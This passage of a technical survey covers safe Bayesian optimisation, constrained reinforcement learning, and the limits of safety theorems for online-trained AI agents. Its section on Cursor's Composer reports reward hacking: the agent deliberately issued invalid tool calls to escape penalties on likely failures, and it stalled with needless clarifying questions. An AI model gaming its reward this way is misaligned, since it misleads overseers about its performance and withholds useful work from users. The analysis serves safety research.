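SafeOpt's theorem concerns the setting it finally recommends, not the total regret accumulated during the trials. If the best reachable score on the dial is 2.7, a trial at a setting that scores 1.1 adds 1.6 to the total regret, even if it only extends the safe set by one notch. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, identify this added regret as a key reason why low total regret had remained largely unexplored in safe Bayesian optimization. They make progress by assuming that the safety score is monotone in one variable, as when a higher dose can only increase side effects.

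In *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) had earlier shown that the total regret of a safe variant of GP-UCB grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They assume that the payoff and safety functions are random draws from known Gaussian processes, whereas Sui and colleagues' guarantee holds for any fixed function within the norm limit, even one an adversary picked.

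Other work protects the learner's total reward instead of limiting each trial. In *conservative bandits*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, the learner has a default action, and its total reward must always be at least a set share of what the default would have earned by then. Suppose the default earns 1 per round and the share is 90%. After 100 rounds on the default, the learner may choose an action that earns nothing 11 times in a row, because 100 is still more than 90% of 111. That may be acceptable for a shop testing prices, but a drone could crash on the first of those 11 failures. The guarantee resembles the one on averages in control, but it must hold at every point of the run, so the learner can offset bad rounds only with the surplus from earlier good ones.

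### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's certificate depends on β, which depends on the norm limit B. Sui and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of more than 360 for a run of 20 trials with δ = 0.01, which would make most problems impossible to explore. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead of this formula, typically a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who set β to 2, note that a constant roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run.

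Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects safety. They generated 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The table reports final performance as the share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum that the algorithm covered.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) |
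|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Runs with a safety violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a safety violation, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

The permitted risk was 1% for the runs with a norm limit. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate across functions was within that allowance, but on the worst function the algorithm failed in more than one run in eight. The average could therefore mislead someone who tests an algorithm on a collection of benchmark problems, because an engineer has only one function. The correct limit prevented all violations but also kept almost a third of the runs from starting.

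The engineer therefore needs a value of B that is neither too low nor much too high, and it is very hard to see how to get one. For a kernel with a length scale of 1, a bell-shaped score curve with height 1 and standard deviation 1 has a norm of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.72, the norm is 1.64, and at 0.70 it is infinite. The last two curves look almost the same on a graph, so a rough idea of the curve's shape is not enough to choose B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. In a follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on such a limit.

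Safety violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale to four times its true value, because the learner then generalized too far from each trial. Fitting the length scale during the run does not reliably prevent this, since a fit to data that the algorithm itself has selected may produce intervals that do not contain the true function. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

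*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) uses Wiener kernel regression to get tighter error bounds under Gaussian noise, which let a learner certify a larger region as safe. These bounds reduce needless caution when the assumptions behind them hold, but they do not correct for wrong assumptions.

### Certifying safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Their algorithm, *LoSBO*, certifies a setting x′ if

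y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

for some trial at x with result y, where E is the largest possible noise. On the dial, a result of 2.4 with noise of at most 0.1 certifies every setting within 2.6 notches. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified setting to try next, so errors in its kernel or its β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and not just with high probability.

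In the same test on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than any version in the table. This is strong evidence for separating safety from search, although the test was easier than real use because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%, which no engineer can do with an unknown system. They also have no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable set, and they suspect it would fail to on some unusual functions.

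A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B. If the score can really fall by 0.8 per notch of the dial, a setting two notches from one with a true score of 2.3 may score only 0.7, and LoSBO would still certify it as safe. People can debate L more easily because it limits how sensitive the outcome is to the setting, and an engineer can often derive such a limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating L from trials on the real system would be circular, because those trials already have to be safe.

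### Cheaper estimates and more parameters

A Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because a basic implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials. In May 2025, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replaced it with a much simpler estimate. Their algorithm, *CoLSafe*, predicts a setting's score as a weighted average of the results within a distance λ, here called the *bandwidth*. The error of this average is at most

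Lλ + a noise term that shrinks roughly like 1/√(number of nearby trials)

The first part is needed because a neighbour's true score can differ by up to Lλ, and more data does not remove that difference. CoLSafe keeps SafeOpt's three sets and has similar guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm stops after finitely many trials with a setting whose score is within twice a chosen error level of the best reachable score. This error level must exceed Lλ. A smaller bandwidth allows a more accurate answer, but fewer trials then count as nearby, so the learner needs more trials overall.

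Baumann and colleagues tested CoLSafe on a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In a simulation with two parameters and 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the last trial, and CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but stopped growing by trial 60, and SafeOpt's eventually grew larger. On the real arm, with three parameters and the manufacturer's controller as the seed, CoLSafe caused no failures and improved faster than SafeOpt. CoLSafe suits a small on-board computer, but an engineer with few trials and plenty of computing time may prefer SafeOpt for its larger safe set.

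Adding parameters is a bigger problem for SafeOpt than adding trials, because SafeOpt checks every setting on a grid. With 50 values per parameter, as in Sui and colleagues' random functions, two parameters give 2,500 settings, three give 125,000 and six give 15.6 billion. Fiedler and colleagues consider such methods impractical beyond three parameters.

Several newer algorithms don't use a grid. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, rewrote SafeOpt's choice of the next trial as a series of optimisation problems for a standard solver. On an industrial positioning machine, their method needed a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive search and tracked the target 30% better than an existing safe learning algorithm. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls, one around each tested setting, so Fiedler and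 colleagues use a solver to search each ball separately. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, offer another alternative, which chooses trials by how informative they are.

A faster search does not reduce the number of trials the learner needs, because each trial is informative mainly about settings within about one length scale. In the drone's first experiment, the range for each gain was 14 length scales wide, so two gains gave a grid of 196 squares, each one length scale wide. Six parameters with the same range would give about 7.5 million cells, far too many to test even a small fraction of them in flight. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest either finding a few combinations of parameters that account for most of the effect or building more structure into the kernel. Both add assumptions, and in a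 safe version the certificate would depend on those too.

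## From single settings to whole policies: safe reinforcement learning

SafeOpt can return to its safe seed after every trial because one trial does not affect the next. A rover exploring Mars has to start each move from where the last one ended, and it may reach a patch of ground that is safe to stand on but has no safe way out. The learner therefore has to check both that a state is safe and that it can get there and back over safe ground.

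### A ledge on a small map

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) studies this problem on a grid. The rover knows where each move leads but not which cells are safe. It may enter only cells whose safety score is at least a given threshold, and it measures scores, with noise, as it travels. As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process gives each cell's lowest plausible score, and a Lipschitz constant extends the guarantee to nearby cells.

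Take a map with two rows of four cells, separated by a ledge. The rover can drop from any upper cell to the one below, but it can climb back only in column 4, where there is a ramp. The threshold is 1, and scores differ by at most 0.5 between neighbouring cells. The rover has explored the upper row, which guarantees these scores:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (ramp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
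| Upper row | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Lower row | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Of the lower cells, those in columns 2 and 4 are certainly safe. The rover may drop down in column 4, since it can climb straight back. It may not drop down in column 2, because the cells on either side might be unsafe and it could not leave without taking a risk. If another measurement raises the guarantee for the upper cell in column 3 from 1.3 to 1.6, the guarantee for the lower cell there rises to 1.1. The rover then has a safe route from column 2 to the ramp, so it may use the lower cells in columns 2 and 3.

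Wachi and Sui turn this into a rule with three conditions. A new cell joins the certified set if its guaranteed score meets the threshold, the rover can enter it in one move from the set (*reachability*), and some path through cells with guaranteed scores leads back to the set (*returnability*). Like recursive feasibility in control, returnability ensures that a safe next move always exists.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every cell the rover visits during the whole run is safe. The bound on exploration time resembles SafeOpt's, multiplied by the number of steps between the two most distant cells, because the rover has to drive to each cell it measures.

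The rover first expands the certified set and then collects rewards inside it. Certifying everything within reach can waste time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The algorithm assigns the highest plausible reward to every cell that might prove safe, and the lowest plausible reward to every certified cell. If the best route under these rewards stays inside the certified set, the rover cannot find a better one by exploring further.

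They tested this on a 40 × 30 grid of real Mars terrain, where slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. None of the five learners they compared took an unsafe action. Their method earned 49% as much reward as a rover that knew the terrain and rewards in advance, and 78% with early stopping. A variant that weights each uncertain cell by its probability of being safe earned 81%. It keeps the safety guarantee but not the proof of near-optimal reward.

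Returnability was easy to satisfy in these tests. The rover could move up, down, left or right, and safety depended only on the cell, so it could always reverse its last move. On terrain with ledges or loose sand, the condition would rule out many more cells. The one-way moves would also have to be specified in advance, because the method assumes that the result of every move is known and not random.

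### Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe RL drops the assumption of known moves and weakens the promise. It uses a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost. The learner runs in episodes of H steps and looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ r(s, a) ] subject to E[ Σ c(s, a) ] ≤ d

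The sums run over one episode, and d is the cost budget. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each collision, d limits its expected number of collisions. The same formulation applies to a language model that must be helpful while keeping a harm score under a limit.

These algorithms assume that someone can always reset the system to a starting state after each episode. A dead end can therefore spoil only the rest of that episode, so the algorithms need no returnability condition.

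The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a budget of 25 collisions per episode allows 250 in one episode out of ten if the others have none. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such limits do not directly prevent unsafe individual decisions, and that an action's risk can change with its context.

### Growing, bounded and zero violation

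A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute a policy's expected cost, so it may exceed the budget while it learns. Early algorithms with guarantees, such as OptCMDP from 2020, assume the most favourable plausible system when estimating both cost and reward. They try any policy that might meet the budget, and learn from those that do not. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists several such algorithms. In all of them, both the regret and the total violation grow like √K over K episodes. Ignoring constant factors, this would allow about 1,000 units of cost over budget in a million episodes.

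Liu and colleagues asked whether a learner could keep √K regret with less violation. The answer depends on what it knows at the start.

| Algorithm | Total violation over K episodes | What the learner must know about safety |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Grows like √K | Only the budget |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | Bounded by a constant | That a strictly safe policy exists, and its expected cost |
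| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | Zero | A strictly safe policy and its expected cost |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | Zero | A strictly safe policy and its expected cost |

A policy is *strictly safe* if its expected cost is below the budget by some slack. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues relax the requirement that OptPess-LP know that policy's exact cost. The algorithm still needs the policy itself, as safe learners in control do.

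In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) test zero-violation learning on a small streaming problem. A device plays media from a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. In each of ten steps, it receives a packet with probability 0.9 over a fast connection or 0.1 over a slow one. The aim is to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast connection at most five times per episode on average. The starting safe policy uses it once on average, which leaves a slack of 4.

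OptPess-LP counts how often each action in each state led to each outcome. It adds to every action's estimated cost an allowance that shrinks like 1/√n after n tries. A policy passes if its pessimistic cost, meaning its expected cost with the allowances included, is within the budget. There may be no policy that passes at first, so the learner repeats the starting policy until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, which is 3 in this example. Policies similar to the starting one then pass too, so the learner can begin exploring beyond it.

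The allowances discourage the learner from trying unfamiliar actions, so OptPess-LP also adds a bonus to their estimated reward. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, the bonus was too small, and the learner kept choosing the starting policy for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second form of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set. This could make it underestimate a policy's cost, but the allowances are large enough to cover the difference. With S states and A actions, the regret bound falls from order H³√(S³AK)/slack to H³S√(AK)/slack, which is ten times smaller with 100 states.

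In results averaged over 20 runs of the streaming problem, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP exceeded it substantially. By the end, DOPE's regret had begun to grow like √K, where K is the number of episodes, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. Starting from a less cautious safe policy reduced DOPE's regret somewhat.

DOPE also has to repeat its starting policy at first, for a number of episodes of order

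S²AH⁴ / slack²

For the streaming problem, with 21 buffer levels and two actions, this is about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the slack would raise this to 2.2 million. These problems have few states, and the method needs a separate count for every state, action and time step, so it cannot handle camera images or text without further assumptions.

For DOPE, "zero violation" means that, with high probability, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the budget. A particular episode can still exceed the budget, for example by using the fast connection eight times. Wachi and Sui's guarantee, by contrast, covers every state the rover enters.

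### Whether safe episodes can pay for unsafe ones

The bounded-violation result is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues add up the differences between expected cost and budget, so policies under budget offset policies over it. Suppose the budget is 10 and a learner's policies alternate between expected costs of 15 and 5. The differences sum to zero, although every second policy is 5 over budget. OptPess-PrimalDual violates the budget in early episodes, and a gradually shrinking safety margin makes later policies cautious enough to offset the excess.

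The constant can also be large. In the streaming problem, it corresponds to using the fast connection in every step of the first 11.6 million episodes, again leaving out constants and logarithms, so the bound rules out nothing for shorter runs.

Newer work uses a stricter measure, called *positive* or *strong* violation, which adds up the excess from episodes over budget and gives no credit for episodes under it. In the alternating example, the strong violation would be 2,500 after 1,000 episodes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs* (2025) explains that under this measure a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing strictly safe policies later. The paper gives guarantees even where no policy stays strictly under budget.

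In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) study the case where an adversary may choose the losses but the costs stay random. If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner does not know it, their algorithm keeps even the positive violation constant. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid bounds that get worse as the slack shrinks.

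Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, address a weakness of *primal-dual* methods such as OptPess-PrimalDual. These methods penalize cost, raising the penalty after the learner exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the learner stays below. The policy can therefore swing back and forth across the limit. The paper uses safety margins that shrink over time to keep the strong violation nearly constant.

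### ActSafe: exploring where the model is unsure

Counting does not work when states are continuous, as in most robots. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, replace the counts with a learned model of the system,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + w(t)

where f can be nonlinear. After each episode, a Gaussian process gives a prediction of f and its uncertainty σ for every state and action. The confidence set contains every function within βσ of the prediction. The model is *calibrated* if this set contains the true f throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

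ActSafe keeps a set of safe policies, much as SafeOpt keeps a set of safe settings. For each policy in the set, it computes the highest expected cost under any plausible f. It can add a new policy that is close enough to one already in the set to stay within the budget. If the budget is 25 and a policy in the set has an expected cost of at most 18, ActSafe can add any policy whose actions differ so little from that policy's that the expected cost cannot rise by more than 7.

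Learning then has two phases. In the first, ActSafe ignores the task and runs the safe policy that visits the states and actions where the model is least certain. The resulting data shrink the confidence set, which lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, it picks the best policy for the task from this larger set of safe policies. A learner that pursued reward from the start could get stuck, as the restricted version of GP-UCB did.

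The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode, and that after enough episodes ActSafe finds a policy within ε of the best one it could safely reach. Its main assumptions are:

- At least one safe policy is available at the start.
- The reward and cost functions are known, and the cost changes smoothly.
- Each component of f has a norm of at most B for a known kernel, and f has a limited slope.
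- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and of the same size everywhere.

The norm limit raises the same problem that Fiedler and colleagues found in SafeOpt, and here the engineer needs a value of B that holds for every component of the system's dynamics. The required number of episodes also grows with the sixth power of the episode length, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for 1,000-step episodes. As with SafeOpt, the safety guarantee holds from the first episode.

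### What the proof covers and what ran

As and colleagues tested two versions of ActSafe. Neither exactly matches the theorem's algorithm, which they describe as difficult to implement for continuous states and actions.

| | Theorem | Gaussian process version | Neural network version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Calibrated interval around the prediction | Gaussian process uncertainty | Disagreement between several networks |
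| Worst-case cost | Maximum over all plausible systems | Highest cost among sampled trajectories | Predicted cost plus a tuned multiple of the disagreement |
| Enforcing the budget | Choose only from the certified set | Large penalty for exceeding it | A solver with a barrier at the budget |
| Evidence of safety | Proof | No cost during learning in the pendulum test | Fewer violations than other algorithms |

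The Gaussian process version of ActSafe learned to swing up a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the model's average prediction broke the limit, as did OPAX, an exploration algorithm that ignores safety. This is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations. ActSafe's final performance was lower than the two unsafe learners'. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the cost budget was zero and every policy would occasionally break the speed limit under Gaussian noise.

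The neural network version controls simulated robots from camera images, with a policy of 750,000 parameters. In the Safety-Gym benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, with a safety budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Training lasted 5 million steps. For the first 200,000 steps, or 4% of the data, the robot had no penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random initial weights cannot yet predict what is safe. This warm-up replaces the theorem's safe starting policy.

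After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the budget much less than three other algorithms, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. On harder versions of the tasks, where the robot gets little or no reward until it is close to success, ActSafe exceeded the budget once, in the goal-reaching task. A result below 25 does not mean that every episode stayed below 25, because As and colleagues estimated expected cost by averaging 50 episodes.

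A simulator could replace the unsafe warm-up. In another experiment, the learner practised for 300,000 steps in one simulation, then moved to a second with different motor gearing and floor damping. It stayed safe after the switch when it used pessimism and the barrier solver, but not always without them. The outcome depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system, and both environments in this experiment were simulated.

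In work that As and colleagues cite, methods with proofs learned safely and from little data on legged robots and other physical systems. Those methods extend SafeOpt and tune simple controllers with a few parameters. To reach 750,000 parameters, several orders of magnitude more, ActSafe keeps the structure of the proved algorithm but replaces each guaranteed quantity with an estimate. If the networks all make the same mistake, their disagreement is small and the safety margin shrinks where it should be large.

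### When the surroundings react

Random noise is a poor model of other people. A driver who sees a car trying to merge may speed up to block it, so the disturbance depends on what the learner does. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a second decision-maker to the model:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ā(t)) + w(t)

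where ā is the action of an adversary. The learner seeks the policy with the best worst-case reward, subject to a limit that has to hold against the adversary that is worst for safety. These may be two different adversaries. One driver could delay the car most by crawling in front of it, while another could endanger it most by swerving. Primal-dual methods combine reward and cost into a single score with a single worst case, so they can miss the dangerous driver. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large penalty when a policy breaks the limit and nothing when it does not.

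Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a calibrated model like ActSafe's but takes the opposite approach to safety: it evaluates its own policy under the most favourable plausible system for both safety and reward, as OptCMDP does. It uses the least favourable plausible system to choose the adversary's policy. It therefore runs policies that may be unsafe. It guarantees that total violation, which safe episodes do not offset, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero but the total can keep rising. Ganguly and colleagues leave achieving zero violation with sublinear regret to future work.

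The bound also contains a factor Cᴴ, where C is greater than 1 and depends on how sharply the system and the policies react to changes. If C is 2, this factor is 1,024 for ten-step episodes and about 10³⁰ for 100-step episodes. The bounds for similar algorithms without safety limits contain the same exponential factor.

In the theorem, the algorithm chooses and runs both the agent's policy and the adversary's in every episode. This is possible in a simulator, or in a test where engineers control the disturbances, but a car on a public road cannot control how other drivers behave.

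Ganguly and colleagues ran RHC-UCRL on two standard simulations, with an ensemble of neural networks as the model and penalties set by hand. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, RHC-UCRL kept the cost below the limit of 30 and approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. RH-UCRL, the version without a safety limit, exceeded that limit from about episode 1,000. In the pendulum task, RHC-UCRL also stayed within its limit but earned less reward than RH-UCRL. Neither simulation meets the theorem's smoothness assumptions. CartPole has only two actions, so its policy must jump between them, and the pendulum's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed height.

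The limits may change while the agent learns. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handles constraints that an adversary can alter between episodes, with regret and strong violation that both grow like √K. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that when rewards and constraints can both change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep regret and violation sublinear against the best policy that meets the constraints on average. The paper's own algorithms get gradually worse as the environment becomes more adversarial, so a learner keeps most of its guarantee when its surroundings change slowly.

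## How deployed agents are trained online, and which assumptions fail

Some companies already retrain AI agents on live use, with much simpler methods than those above. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Composer, its coding agent that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer's weights from users' reactions as often as every five hours.

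### A new version every five hours

Cursor first used this approach for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

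0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model chooses among possible actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)

where π is the probability of the chosen action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The random choices supply the excitation that pushes supply in control.

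The formula is valid only for data that the current policy produced. Cursor therefore must release each checkpoint to users before it can compute the next one, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

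Composer's cycle has the same structure:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on test suites, including its own CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint.

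Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These averages measure ordinary usefulness. They would barely change if the new version destroyed a user's files once in every million sessions, so they provide little evidence about rare, serious failures.

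Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks with less frequent feedback. A task that took an agent a whole day would last longer than four or five checkpoints, so the user's feedback would apply to a policy that Cursor had already replaced.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer found two ways to improve its reward without helping users, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

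Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid *tool calls*, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Its model Composer learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, just like a reward of 0, so the invalid call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

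In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of edits would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

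Tab's reward makes silence worth zero by design, and Composer's reward did something similar by accident. For a coding agent, asking a question is the closest equivalent to the zero policy in Hutchinson and colleagues' method, because it is almost always safe but accomplishes little. A developer who penalised harmful edits heavily without rewarding useful ones could also push an agent toward safe but unproductive actions.

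Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users complain while a simulated test records a higher score. They treat each exploit as a bug report, which is reasonable when the damage is a failed command or an unnecessary question. This works less well for a leaked password, because the user may never notice the leak and cannot undo it. Like OptCMDP, Cursor learns from some violations only after they have happened.

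Agents can also exploit loopholes in simulated training. Pulse 2.0's article *Cursor* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, found new ways to do this.

### Other systems that learn from use

Meta followed a slower schedule for the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased how widely and how deeply users engaged with the characters. The other did not, so even at this slower pace, tests before release did not guarantee an improvement in use.

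Nie and colleagues found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they trained their main reward model on comparisons by paid annotators. They also tried to predict several kinds of user reaction, but used only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. They picture each release as a step across an unknown landscape that they assume is reasonably smooth, and they try to keep the steps small enough to avoid overfitting. SafeOpt also assumes smoothness, but it requires a numerical limit on how quickly the function can change, and it uses that limit to certify each step.

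*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains Tencent's code-completion model on programmers' corrections. It waits until a programmer has finished with a section of code, then trains the model to produce what the programmer left there. Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the model learns to imitate finished code rather than maximise a reward, it should have fewer opportunities for exploits like Composer's, but it also has less reason to try anything its users would not have written.

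Individuals may soon be able to do the same with personal agents. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source framework that updates an agent's weights while it serves users. A separate model reads the user's next message or a tool's output and scores the agent's previous action as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a correction, such as that the agent should have checked a file first, the framework also turns the correction into a training hint. In tests with simulated users, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

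### The assumptions behind the theorems

None of these systems has a bound on the probability of breaking a limit. Theorems from control and safe reinforcement learning provide such bounds, but most of their assumptions fail for an agent that writes code or handles email.

| Assumption | What the proofs use it for | Does it hold for a coding or office agent? | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
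| Observed state of fixed size | Regression on past states, and a check on the next one | No, the agent sees only part of the user's files, accounts and intentions | A few logged quantities, such as money spent or files changed |
| Few unknown parameters | A confidence set that shrinks within a realistic run | Not if the unknowns are the weights of a large network | Learning only a few settings |
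| Noise independent of the learner | Prediction errors that average out | Not when users, attackers or the model itself react | Randomised comparisons, or a worst-case opponent |
| Fixed dynamics | Old data that still describe the system | Not after changes to tools, users or weights | Fresh tests after each change |
| Constraint is a known function of the state | Converting model error into a safety margin | For spending and file access, but not for "be careful with this data" | Checkable rules for the most dangerous actions |
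| Starting safe policy with slack | A safe fallback, and room to explore | Developers have a tested version, but no proof and no known slack | A frozen checkpoint with measured failure rates, or a restricted mode |
| Recovery from mistakes | Errors that fade, or a return to safe states | For files with backups, but not for sent emails | Snapshots, sandboxes, and approval before irreversible actions |

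Besides being large, an agent's state is only partly observed. In the room, the current temperature tells the controller all it needs to know about the past. An agent receives a text of varying length that omits much of what determines the result of its actions. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if a backup exists and disastrous if it does not, but the two situations may look identical to the agent. A regression would treat this difference as noise, even though it can be the same for every action in a session. Logging a few quantities avoids this problem because the model no longer has to predict everything else.

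### Why a confidence set over weights is useless

An agent's weights belong to its policy, and the developer knows them exactly. In control, the confidence set covers the unknown *system*, which for an agent is how users, files and online services respond to its actions. A developer could train a second network to predict those responses and try to build a confidence set over that network's weights.

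The formula for linear systems shows how poorly this would work even if the network were linear. The table assumes noise of size 1, λ = 1, S = 1, δ = 0.05, and observations z of length 1 that cover as many different directions as possible, equally often. The last column gives the guaranteed bound on the error for a direction with the fewest observations.

| Unknown coefficients | Observations | Guaranteed prediction error |
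|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | ±0.08 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±15 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | ±84 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | ±83,000 |

Before seeing any data, the engineer knows from S = 1 that a prediction of zero can be wrong by at most 1. With two unknowns, the data shrink this bound about twelvefold. With 1,000 or more, the confidence set gives a weaker guarantee than the initial assumption, so the engineer could ignore the data for safety purposes. The bottom row is realistic in scale, since Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters according to the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with a trillion unknowns would take about 4 × 10²⁷ observations.

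Safe exploration can work even with many unknowns. SafeOpt's Gaussian process can describe functions with infinitely many, because its kernel makes most of them unimportant. But this requires a suitable kernel and a correct limit on the function's norm, and that limit is hard to obtain even for simple curves. Neural networks add another difficulty, because swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the behaviour, while a small change to other weights may alter the behaviour a great deal. A region of plausible weights therefore does not give a useful range of plausible outcomes.

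Approximate measures of uncertainty can still help a model learn. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Google DeepMind from human choices between answers. They used a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to decide what to explore. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched standard training on 200,000. However, nothing guarantees that the true reward lies within the estimated range. ActSafe's neural network version has the same weakness.

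### Surroundings that react and change

The confidence set is valid only if the next disturbance averages zero, whatever the learner has just done. Users violate this assumption because their behavior changes in response to the agent. If they come to trust a coding agent and check its work less carefully, they will keep more of its edits even if the edits are no better, and a learner that counts kept edits as successes will register this as an improvement.

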